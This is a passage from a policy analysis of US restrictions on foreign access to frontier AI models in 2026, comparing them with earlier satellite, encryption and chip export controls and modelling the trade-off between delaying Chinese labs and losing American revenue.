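Some customers may have moved to OpenAI, another American supplier. Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026) compared card spending in July with June and found that Anthropic had retaken the lead from OpenAI. Customers switching to OpenAI could explain why Anthropic temporarily lost the lead, but there could be other reasons.

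Few American businesses left Anthropic altogether. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the proportion paying Anthropic rose by 1.1 percentage points in July and reached 43.8% in August. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that businesses buying AI for the first time were still choosing American developers. But Ramp's figures cover only the United States, so they would not show whether companies elsewhere stopped relying on Claude. Foreign customers had the most reason to do so.

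Investors also seem to have regarded the damage as largely reversible. During the suspension, the forecasting company FutureSearch lowered its estimates for Anthropic's planned share sale. After the government lifted the controls, FutureSearch raised its pessimistic valuation of Anthropic from about $627 billion to about $720 billion, while its median estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. It expected Anthropic to keep warning investors about export controls, because the government had shown that it could use them.

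### What buyers concluded

The clearest change was in how businesses talked about American models. Fortune (2026) reported on July 2 that potential customers, especially in Europe, now thought it might be unwise to rely on these models for anything essential, and that more American companies were discussing open models. Allied governments had also lost a tool for defending their networks, which gave them another argument for developing their own models. Forrester warned in a post on the episode, *Total Recall*, that "generally available" had become a conditional term.

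Poe Zhao, an analyst quoted in *Quantitative Analysis*, expected developers to move some of their work to GLM-5.2 rather than replace their other models overnight. The study also found that some developers had completed small projects with GLM-5.2 without noticing a difference, while others complained that it went in circles and doubted itself. GLM-5.2 used about as many tokens per task as Opus 4.8 and more than twice as many as GPT-5.5, so it saved less money than its low price suggested.

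By late August, analysts and investors were telling Hammond that worries about further limits had receded and that customers had come to care more about price and performance than about political uncertainty. This weakens the prediction that one withdrawal would do lasting damage to trust, but they were mostly describing Anthropic's US customers, and some of the sources had invested in the company. The worries also faded during two months without another suspension, and a second order would presumably bring them back.

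The suspension is a poor guide to what would happen if a company lost a model it had used for a year. Nearly everyone who lost Fable 5 had been using another model the week before and could go back to it. Users quickly replaced the missing model, but they had an easy replacement from the same American company. The suspension therefore hardly tested whether they would choose a Chinese model if they had no such fallback.

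### What Chinese labs lost

The suspension is even weaker evidence about whether restrictions slow Chinese research. Labs that wanted to train on a US model's answers could still use Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. For 18 days, they lost only the advantage Fable 5 had over those models.

Moonshot must have done most of Kimi K3's training before Fable 5 existed, so K3's strength in July does not prove that losing access was harmless. A lab preparing a model for the autumn might have needed Fable's answers more, but it could start collecting them again on July 1.

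Even if the suspension had set every Chinese lab back by the full 18 days, which is surely an overestimate, the delay would have been too short to detect in Epoch AI's scores.

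## What earlier US export restrictions did to rivals and to market share

The June suspension ended after 18 days, too soon to show what a longer restriction would do. But the United States has restricted exports of other technologies for years. It limited exports of strong encryption software through the 1990s, put commercial satellites under arms-export rules in 1999, and has controlled sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Each time, American exporters warned that foreign competitors would take their customers.

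### Communications satellites

In the 1990s, Chinese rockets launched some American-built satellites. Two of those launches failed, and the manufacturers Hughes and Loral allegedly helped the Chinese rocket company find out why. Critics in Congress feared that the advice would also improve Chinese missiles. In 1998 Congress returned commercial satellites to the State Department's munitions list under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). From March 1999, American companies needed arms-export approval to sell satellites and their components abroad, even to allies.

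The US share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63% in 1996–1998 to 41% in 2002–2005, according to the *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014) by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls. Orders dropped sooner. Mowry (2000) reported in *Common Ground*, a trade-magazine column, that American manufacturers won 75% of contracts for commercial geostationary satellites from 1995 to 1999 but 38% in the first seven months of 2000. Operators order at most a few dozen of these satellites a year, so a handful of contracts could account for much of that drop.

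In 2002 the French manufacturer Alcatel Space began advertising "ITAR-free" satellites, built without American parts so that customers could launch them on Chinese rockets without US approval. Satellite Today's *ITAR* (2008) reported that Indonesia's Indosat had chosen one for a 2009 launch. Alcatel's market share rose from about 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004, according to The Space Review.

In the Bureau of Industry and Security's first survey, American companies estimated that the rules had cost them an average of $588 million a year in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006. In its second, they estimated total losses of $988 million to $2 billion for 2009–2012, or roughly $250 million to $500 million a year. The industry's trade association put the losses at $21 billion from 1999 to 2009, according to Space War's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components* (2012). That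 is nearly $2 billion a year, more than three times the first survey's average. All these figures come from companies or lobbyists who wanted looser rules.

Survey respondents described how the losses came about. Some foreign contractors asked American suppliers to leave ITAR-controlled parts out of their bids, and others would pay more to avoid an American supplier. One large company turned down an order for magnets from a Canadian satellite supplier because it could not tell whether the rules covered them, although the Canadian firm said they did not. Vague rules therefore prevented sales that the government had never meant to stop. Similarly, Anthropic shut out American customers in June because it could not check anyone's nationality.

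In *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, a paper published by the think tank CSIS, Hoffner (2020) disputes most of this account. The US share was already recovering by 2009 and reached 69% in 2013, above its level before the 1999 law, even though the law was still in force. The industry's figures record revenue when a satellite is launched, at least three years after the order, so much of the 63% in 1996–1998 came from satellites ordered under ITAR, before it was briefly relaxed in 1996. The first ITAR-free satellite appeared in the revenue figures only in April 2005, so such satellites can explain very little of the fall to 41%.

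Hoffner blames the fall in American market share on the telecommunications crash of the early 2000s, which bankrupted the American satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar. A worldwide slump would lower the American share only if it hurt American manufacturers more than others, but losing big customers at home could have done that. The crash explains Mowry's figures less easily, because they count orders from early 2000, before most of the crash. American companies probably did lose orders because of the rule in its first years, but it did not make them lose the market.

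The European alternative was also weaker than advertised. The State Department discovered that the Spacebus 4000, the most profitable satellite sold as ITAR-free, contained American parts from suppliers that had failed to get licenses. By 2013 its manufacturer, Thales Alenia Space, had given up the ITAR-free line.

After two decades, there were several estimates of what the restriction cost, but nobody seems to have measured its effect on China, even though China was the reason for it. China launched a test satellite for its own navigation system in 2000. Hoffner ends by recommending research into how much the rules slowed Chinese development.

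Congress repealed the 1999 law in January 2013, as Ostrove describes in *Changing U.S. Export Laws Affect Satellite Production Going Forward*, and many satellites moved back to the Commerce Department's looser list in 2014. The ban on sales to China stayed, so the United States ended up with roughly what Anthropic now proposes for AI, a tight restriction on China and easier sales to everyone else.

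### Encryption software

Encryption programs scramble a message so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. Each extra bit in the key doubles the number of keys a spy has to try. From 1992, American companies could fairly easily export mass-market software with 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. Stronger products generally needed a State Department license, though banks and the foreign offices of American companies usually got one. The government wanted to keep strong encryption away from people whose messages its intelligence agencies hoped to read.

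Encryption with 40-bit keys soon proved too weak. In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit message in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did it in eight days with one $83,000 computer. That machine could try every 40-bit key in 15 days. At the same speed, it would have needed about 2,700 years to try every 56-bit key, the length used in the US government's own encryption standard.

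The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study by a committee of experts, concluded that US export controls had slowed the use of encryption worldwide. American programs dominated the market, and almost no foreign company built encryption into ordinary software such as word processors. But the major powers wrote their own encryption, which the controls could not affect. The committee also admitted that few Americans used encryption, though they could buy it at any strength. Lack of interest might therefore explain the slow uptake as much as the controls did.

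When the security company Trusted Information Systems briefed the committee, its survey had identified 450 foreign encryption products. The committee read the manuals for some of them and found alarming flaws. One Israeli product let users choose a key with no characters. The committee had no reason to think that comparable American products were better on average. Free programs were also available online, but the committee thought businesses were unlikely to rely on them because most were inconvenient and had no established company behind them.

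Estimates of lost sales varied widely. One industry group cited $160 million of known losses in 1993, while another said $6 billion to $9 billion of revenue was at risk. The committee could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. One reason was that foreign customers who never invited an American company to bid left no record, and the price might have put them off anyway. Anyone trying to count the European companies that decided against Claude after June 2026 will have the same problem.

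The limits also weakened products at home. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered a version with stronger encryption in shops and one with only 40-bit encryption online, where foreigners could download it. Most Americans used the online version because it was easier to get.

The National Research Council recommended that the government encourage wide use of encryption. In January 2000, the Commerce Department let companies export consumer encryption products of any key length to most countries after a single technical review. American companies still dominated browsers and operating systems at the time, so the fear that they would lose the software market had not come true.

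US companies may have been saved by timing, because the limits ended when online shopping and banking were only just making strong encryption essential. The National Research Council committee had warned that software is hard to replace once a company builds its operations on it. Lotus found that when about 200 people in a company used Notes, demand grew rapidly until everyone had it. If the limits had lasted another ten years, foreign companies might have won those customers first. The committee also doubted that lifting the controls would by itself secure foreign markets, so the good outcome does not prove that liberalization caused it.

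### Nvidia's sales in China

In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that the rules allowed. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on one of these, the H800. The government tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024, and in 2025 it required export licenses for the H20, another chip made for China. Nvidia sold no H20s in China in its quarter ending July 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*.

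Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company had held about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls (*Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall*, 2026). In the first half of 2026, its share was 34%. It shipped 678,000 AI chips, down 44% from a year earlier, while Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000, according to the research firm IDC (TechNode, *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%*, 2026). Nine of the eleven Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks increased their shipments. These figures count chips regardless of their power. The Chinese suppliers' share would be smaller if measured by computing capacity.

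This is the clearest loss of market share in the three cases, but Washington caused only part of it. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much better chip than the H20. The US government relaxed its licensing policy in January 2026 and approved ten buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent. By then Beijing was promoting domestic chips, and it restricted H200 imports. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval.

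Beijing might eventually have pushed Nvidia out even without American controls, since its five-year plans already made technological self-reliance a priority before 2022. But Chinese companies had little reason to settle for Huawei's chips until the controls stopped them from buying Nvidia's best ones.

Nvidia has hardly suffered so far. Its data-center revenue more than doubled in a year to $107.6 billion for the quarter, and the $2.4 billion from China was about 2% of that, according to Nvidia's results. Growing demand elsewhere let it replace the sales it lost. A 2024 CSIS study of thirty firms found that the controls had not harmed innovation, though another CSIS paper that year warned that Chinese companies were designing American parts out of their products. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites both. The controls could still do long-term harm if Huawei becomes good enough to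 compete for customers outside China.

### Whether chip controls slowed Chinese AI

Supporters of the controls point to how few advanced chips China can make. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, estimated that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the same raw computing power as an H100, so even the 600,000 in Hong Kong have more than seven times the capacity of Huawei's Horinger data center.

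Chinese labs also still prefer Nvidia's chips for their hardest work. Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that domestic suppliers had passed half of the Chinese market by July, but Nvidia still led in training frontier models. One reason is that the software for Chinese chips is buggy and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Epoch AI expects Huawei's memory shortage to ease, with Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory shrinking from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But it also expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period, which would undo much of Huawei's gain.

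Critics reply that scarcity led Chinese engineers to become more efficient. In January 2025, just after DeepSeek's R1 appeared, a Brookings article cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argued that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) looked for such a response in several kinds of data. They found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers put relatively more effort into methods that save computing power, such as compressing models and running them more efficiently.

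Jin and colleagues also counted forks, the copies that programmers make of a software project to work on it themselves. Around major US policy events, forks of Chinese projects related to language models rose by 0.143 per project per week, compared with 0.012 for American ones. The difference is large in relative terms, but it amounts to about one extra copy of each project every two months. It could also have other causes, such as the release of ChatGPT, which came less than two months after the first chip controls and would have drawn programmers everywhere to such projects. Jin and colleagues report only that the controls are associated with these changes.

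Both readings can be right, because they partly concern different companies. The controls protected Huawei from a better competitor and gave it customers, while labs such as DeepSeek had to use fewer and worse chips. More efficient methods made up for some of what the labs lost, but this does not show that the controls helped them, because a lab with the same methods and plenty of chips would be better off.

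It is much harder to say how many months the controls added to the US lead. By Epoch AI's measure, the lead did not grow steadily as Washington tightened the controls. That rules out a spectacular success, but the controls may still have helped, because nobody knows whether Chinese labs would have caught up by now with unlimited Nvidia chips. The delays of a few months that insiders now predict would come from the November 2026 rule on overseas computing, which closes a route around the earlier controls.

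### How model access compares

The US government has little experience of controlling AI models. A January 2025 framework put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect. The underlying export-control law remained, as *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) explains, and the Commerce Department invoked it in the June 2026 letter to Anthropic. The older cases are therefore the best guide to a long restriction on models, though none is a close match.

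| | Satellites | Encryption software | Chips | Access to a closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What foreign buyers keep after a cutoff | Satellites they already own | Every copy they already have | Chips they already own | Only the answers they saved |
| What a rival learns from using the product | Little about how to build one | Little that was not already published | Little about how to make one | Some of the model's abilities, through distillation |
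| Main substitute | European satellites | Foreign and free programs, often clumsy | Chinese chips, much weaker | Chinese open-weight models, some months behind |

Restrictions on models take effect faster than restrictions on chips, provided the restricted lab cannot get in under another name or switch to another American model. A lab that had bought H800 chips could keep training with them after Washington banned further sales, whereas a lab that loses access to Claude must stop using it immediately. Model restrictions are also harsher for honest customers. A foreign company that already owns Nvidia chips has years to plan for a ban, while Fable 5's users had no time. Model customers may therefore become wary of American suppliers after a much shorter interruption than chip customers would.

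The case for restriction is stronger for AI models than for satellites because of distillation, in which a lab trains its own model on another model's answers. Indosat could not have learned to build a satellite by sending television signals through one. The danger that alarmed Congress came from engineers discussing failed launches, and a rule about those conversations might have dealt with it without restricting sales. Ordinary use of a model passes on some of the valuable knowledge, so it makes more sense to control what customers can extract. But a lab keeps the answers it has already collected, so cutting off access late in a model's life denies it less.

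The encryption case is less encouraging for supporters of restriction. The National Research Council thought the controls worked partly because foreign companies had not filled the gap that American ones left. In AI, Chinese labs have already filled much of that gap with open-weight models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) adds that chip controls may slow the training of future substitutes but cannot stop a Chinese lab from publishing a model it has already trained. However, a free AI model that is six months behind still fails at some jobs the best American model can do, whereas a free encryption program with a strong key protected a message as well as an expensive one did.

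The cost to American companies would depend on how much other business they had. Nvidia lost most of its sales in China but still doubled its revenue because it had buyers elsewhere. Satellite makers lost orders during a slump, when each one mattered. Anthropic was closer to Nvidia's position in June, when it was short of computing capacity and could have given other customers some of the capacity that excluded customers were using. A developer with idle data centers couldn't make up for lost customers this way.

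Lifting a restriction may not bring the customers back. When Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, Chinese internet companies wanted to buy it, but their own government held up the shipments. American satellite makers did regain their market share, even before Congress changed the export law, probably because most of their customers had remained free to buy from them.

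## How Beijing and other governments would change the outcome

The arguments for and against US restrictions mostly leave out what other governments might do. The warning that customers would move to China depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish the weights of their best models or sell access to them abroad. That is partly up to Beijing, which began considering limits of its own in 2026.

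### Beijing's talks and the October draft

In early July, Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had spent the past month discussing limits on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Three people familiar with the talks said Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai took part. The talks covered both closed and more open models, including unreleased ones. Two of the sources said the limits might cover only future models, and it was unclear whether they would take effect.

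In May, Chinese legal experts suggested a three-tier system of controls on AI releases. Developers would only have to register basic open-source tools, while more advanced technology would need a security review. The most sensitive frontier models would stay unreleased or stay inside China.

The talks began at about the time of the US order against Fable 5, but the timing is the only evidence that they were a response to it. Two of Reuters' sources said Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April, against China. Beijing was already trying to keep Chinese AI at home that month, when it ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI startup founded in China.

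The rules Beijing proposed on October 16 were much milder than the July talks had suggested. They would add 23 AI technologies to the list of exports that are banned or need a license, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). China would ban exports of technology that uses AI to write and alter malicious code, and require a license to export AI tools that help find software flaws. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

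*商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) explains that the draft treats a model differently depending on how it reaches foreigners. A company that installs a restricted model on computers abroad would be exporting technology, but one that sells access to the same model through an API, a website or an app would not. Publishing weights would require a license, which the ministry promises to grant almost automatically. The rules would not cover anything already public.

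The consultation closed on November 15, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. In the meantime, companies must register before they export the listed technologies, according to 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on October 22, six days after the draft came out, an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 weights also went public around then, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

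The process looks light so far, but it gives the ministry a chance to intervene before a release, and the ministry could be stricter later.

### What closed Chinese models would mean for customers

In mid-November Alibaba launched its newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, which it presented as a rival to the best American models, but did not release the weights, Bloomberg reported. No final rule required Alibaba to withhold them, and the decision may have been purely commercial. Chinese developers often publish weights to attract users, according to BOFIT (2026), a research institute at Finland's central bank. A company that expects to sell access to a model has less reason to give it away. Leaders of Chinese labs said in July that the government was not pressing them to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of an AI conference in Shanghai.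 The report suggests, however, that the labs' consensus in favor of open weights may be less durable than they think.

Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, but those weights fall behind as newer models come out. If every Chinese developer stopped publishing weights now, with the US lead at four to eight months, then a year later the best downloadable Chinese model would be 16 to 20 months behind the best American one. That model might still satisfy a law firm that had trained its copy on its own documents, but it would not satisfy most customers who wanted a frontier model.

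Customers who choose Chinese models for their price could keep using them through an API, which the October draft would not restrict. But closed weights would remove the main attraction of Chinese models for customers worried about another sudden cutoff like the June suspension. A Chinese developer can switch off an API as quickly as Anthropic can, and Beijing could order it to.

If Beijing blocked API access too, foreign customers would have no new Chinese models to move to. Semafor's *China mulls curbing foreign access to its AI models* points out that this would raise costs for many American businesses and could undermine China's offer of open models as a development tool for poorer countries. Xi Jinping promoted open source at the Shanghai conference, where he also presented a new international AI organization with 29 founding signatories, none of them a major Western democracy. The October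 draft promises easier technology exports among the organization's members, so Beijing may prefer to reward friendly governments with access rather than cut everyone off.

In July, Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* sensibly concluded that Chinese open models were unlikely to disappear, but that businesses should not take future releases for granted.

Ending open releases could also slow Chinese labs, which build on one another's published models. If Beijing stopped DeepSeek from publishing weights, other Chinese labs couldn't build on its new models unless DeepSeek shared the weights privately. The US lead might then grow without any new American restriction.

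### Third countries and local copies

Customers who lose access to a closed model may replace it with a foreign one. When OpenAI blocked access from China in July 2024, Chinese programmers turned to open models, which at the time were mostly Meta's, according to The Star's *China is spending billions to become an AI superpower* (2025). The strongest open models are now Chinese, so a similar switch elsewhere would favor China. That could change if an American or European developer published a better one.

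Governments can also build national models on open weights. Singapore's national AI program built a version of Sea-Lion, its model for Southeast Asian languages, on Alibaba's Qwen. Earlier versions used American open models. Whether this counts as a gain for China depends on where the model runs.

| How a customer uses a Chinese model | Who gets paid | Who can see the data | Who can cut off access |
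|---|---|---|---|
| Through the developer's app or API | The Chinese developer | The Chinese developer | The developer or Beijing |
| Through a foreign company that hosts the weights | The host, and the developer if they agreed to share revenue | The host | The host or its government |
| On the customer's own computers | Suppliers of chips and electricity | The customer | The customer's own government |

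If a Singaporean agency runs Sea-Lion on its own Nvidia chips, an American company may earn more from the project than any Chinese one. Alibaba does gain some influence, since local engineers learn to work with Qwen and may find it easiest to use again for the next version. But Singapore's switch from American models shows that this influence can be temporary.

Sakana promises that its Fugu Ultra model is free of export-control risk, but whether that is true depends on the product's components. If a Japanese service sends difficult requests to an American model in the background, an American order can still interrupt it. Europe has Mistral, which publishes the weights of many of its models. Some European customers had more reason to consider Mistral after June, but its models are weaker than the best Chinese ones.

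Any country that trains its own frontier model needs chips, and the best ones come from Nvidia. Fudan University argues that the United States is moving toward a system in which a country may need White House approval to train frontier models. As a Chinese institution, Fudan has an interest in presenting American technology as risky, but US chip controls do give Washington this kind of power over other countries.

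Washington is also trying to win these countries as customers. The American AI Exports Program promotes packages that contain everything from chips to models. A government that accepts one gets better technology than it could build alone, but an order from Washington could then affect both its chips and its models. Private companies may help too. According to Semafor, Mark Zuckerberg has promised "aggressive" pricing for Meta's first premium AI, which could appeal to customers who now choose Chinese models because they are cheap.

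### American limits on Chinese models

Washington could also restrict Chinese models in the United States to keep American customers from switching to them. By December 2026 it had taken several steps against Chinese AI companies, but few affected ordinary customers.

The clearest limit applies to federal agencies, which the Department of Homeland Security ordered in late July to remove DeepSeek. The department published the order in October, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. The order covers most civilian agencies and includes technology that other companies developed using DeepSeek's models. Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026) notes that the department did not specify the security threats that prompted the order.

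*DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the order does not affect private computers or personal use, and that agencies may struggle to identify other companies' products that contain DeepSeek. The order could still influence private companies, because a software firm that uses DeepSeek and sells to both banks and federal agencies would have to maintain a separate version without it or stop using it altogether.

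A broader ban on Chinese open models would affect many more businesses. In July, leading American AI companies said they wanted Chinese models to stay available, and an industry letter defended open models, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed with part of the letter, doubting that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He was more concerned with chip exports, distillation and safety tests for all models.

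The Entity List requires companies to get a license before they send American technology to a listed firm, but it does not stop Americans from using that firm's products. The Commerce Department listed Z.ai in January 2025, and anyone could still download its GLM-5.2 model a year and a half later. Listing DeepSeek would therefore do more to limit its access to American technology than to keep customers away from its models.

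In 2025, a government committee approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, Stan reported in June in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026). In November, the Commerce Department instead added seven companies in Southeast Asia over the risk that they would divert advanced chips. One is an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). The department will normally refuse licenses for all seven, though it did not state in its rule that any diversion had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026).

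The US government has mostly responded to distillation with accusations, such as the September advisory covered in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Bills on distillation were still pending in Congress in December, and any that do not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

Washington imposed sanctions in October on five Chinese companies linked to a former Google engineer accused of stealing intellectual property, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). That case concerns alleged theft from inside a company, so it is weak evidence of how Washington would treat a lab that collected a public model's answers.

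China's commerce ministry objected to both the sanctions and the federal ban. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that the ministry threatened "all necessary measures" without naming any, and in the same statement urged the United States to use the two countries' new AI dialogue. Beijing could retaliate outside AI models, since China controls many of the raw materials that chipmakers need, as BOFIT points out. It could also tighten the October draft before finalizing it, though the ministry says the draft is not aimed at any country.

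If Washington banned Chinese models from the whole American market, US developers would keep some domestic customers they might otherwise lose. But a bank in Brazil could still use DeepSeek, and American startups that depend on cheap Chinese models would face higher costs. If American companies also withheld their newest models, US businesses would be left with older American models or open models from countries other than China.

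### Four combinations

The table shows where users would probably go, depending on whether each country keeps its models open or closed for a year or more. A closed United States means all American developers withhold their newest models from foreign customers but keep selling older ones. A closed China means Chinese developers neither publish new weights nor sell new models abroad. Chinese weights that are already public remain available in every case.

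| US access | Chinese models | Who gains users |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Open | Both countries. American companies keep most consumers and much of the spending, while Chinese models attract developers who want low prices or their own copy. |
| Closed | Open | Older American models at first, then Chinese models as they overtake them. Hosting firms and national projects that use Chinese weights also gain. |
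| Open | Closed | American companies, especially those with cheap or open models. Mistral and other developers outside both countries gain some customers who want to run a model themselves. |
| Closed | Closed | Developers in third countries, though they start from weaker models. Many users stay with older American models or the last Chinese weights. |

In December 2026 the world was close to the first case, and Qwen4-Max was a small step toward the third. The warning about losing the market describes the second case, in which Chinese companies could win foreign customers that American companies had turned away. Beijing would give up those customers if it closed its models too, so an American restriction would give it a stronger commercial reason to keep them open. It might still close them if it came to fear what foreigners could do with them, as Washington did with Fable 5.

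## Comparing time gained with revenue lost

A restriction slows Chinese labs and reduces American companies' revenue. Comparing the two effects requires a common unit, such as months of progress per year. If a restriction means Chinese labs make only eleven months' worth of progress in a year, it has delayed them by one month. If the lost revenue slows American labs by the same amount, the American lead does not change.

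The model below compares the time gained with the revenue lost. It is illustrative, because nobody has measured most of its inputs. It is mainly useful for finding out which inputs matter.

### Two formulas and three cases

The first formula estimates how much a restriction slows Chinese labs:

Chinese delay = 12 · a · e · (1 − s)

Here a is the share of Chinese progress that depends on access to American models, e is the share of that access the restriction cuts off, and s is the share of the loss that Chinese labs make up by other routes. Suppose a is 0.25, which is a guess, since nobody has published a credible percentage. Access then accounts for three months of Chinese progress each year. Cutting off half of that access removes 1.5 months, and if the labs make up 40% of the loss, the delay is 0.9 months per year.

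The second formula estimates how much lost revenue slows American labs:

US loss = 12 · (1 − (1 − f·c)^k)

Here f is the share of revenue lost and c is the share of computing that revenue pays for, so f·c is the share of computing lost. The exponent k describes how strongly progress responds to computing. A lab with half the chips would progress half as fast if k were 1, 76% as fast if k were 0.4, and as fast as before if k were 0.

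All three cases below assume a = 0.25, s = 0.4, c = 0.5 and k = 0.4. In the first, American companies stop selling to foreigners, but Chinese labs keep half their access through accounts that look American. In the second, the companies sell no models to anyone. In the third, they sell to everyone but guard against distillation, which halves what Chinese labs get and costs the companies 2% of revenue.

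| Case | e | f | Chinese delay, months a year | US loss, months a year | Change in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign access closed | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| Full closure | 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.9 | −1.1 |
| Guarded public access | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.05 | +0.85 |

The next table gives the value at which each result reverses if one input changes and the others stay the same.

| Input | Foreign access closed | Full closure | Guarded public access |
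|---|---|---|---|
| a, Chinese progress owed to access | above 0.28 | above 0.40 | below 0.013 |
| e, access closed | above 0.57 | already at its maximum | below 0.03 |
| s, loss made up by other routes | below 0.32 | below 0.03 | above 0.97 |
| f, revenue lost | below 0.35 | below 0.67 | above 0.35 |
| c, computing paid for by revenue | below 0.44 | below 0.33 | no possible value |
| k, responsiveness to computing | below 0.35 | below 0.23 | no plausible value |

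The first result is too close to call, because changing any one input by 10% to 20% reverses it, and nobody knows any of the inputs that precisely. Full closure looks worse, but several modest changes to the inputs together would make it come out ahead. With a, s and k all at 0.3, it delays Chinese labs by 2.5 months and American labs by 2.3. Guarded access comes out ahead under almost any assumptions because it delays American labs so little.

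### Revenue in the companies' accounts

Anthropic went public in November 2026, so it had to publish its accounts. About a third of its 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). Using a third for f instead of 0.4 cuts the US loss from closing foreign access to 0.84 months. The restriction then lengthens the lead, but only by less than two days a year.

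A third could be too low, because a multinational that can't use Claude in its Frankfurt office might move its American staff to another model too. Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra's company profile *Anthropic*. Many of its biggest clients have no long-term contract (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*). OpenAI may also depend more on foreign customers than Anthropic does, since ChatGPT has users worldwide.

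The estimate of lost revenue could also be too high if foreigners lost only the newest models and kept paying for older ones. It is unclear how many would. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. But that figure reflects what customers choose when all the models are on sale, and it includes cheap recent models as well as the most capable ones.

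Anthropic's way of counting revenue exaggerates the loss somewhat. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic records the whole bill as revenue and the cloud company's cut as a marketing cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. About 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through cloud companies. If it lost one of those sales, it would also avoid paying the cloud company's cut.

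For guarded access, we can estimate f roughly from the accounts. Sacra reports that Anthropic estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue over the nine months came from customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms. That includes customers who broke rules unrelated to distillation, but leaves out honest customers who might leave because of the filters. At 7%, the US would lose 0.17 months, still far less than the 0.9 months gained. To justify that loss, the safeguards would need to cut off about a tenth of Chinese labs' access, which a company might not achieve if it guards its model while its competitors don't.

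### How much computing revenue pays for

The value of c changed greatly within a year. Dividing revenue by total operating costs gives a rough estimate of c, assuming that revenue and investors' money were split between chips and other costs in the same proportions.

| Company and period | Revenue | Operating costs | Revenue as a share of costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $12.7 billion | 36% |
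| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $34 billion | 38% |
| Anthropic, January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion | $34.5 billion | 96% |

The OpenAI figures come from accounts leaked to the press, as Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* explains. Anthropic's 2025 costs come from Almazora, and its 2026 costs are the sum of the revenue and operating loss in Sacra.

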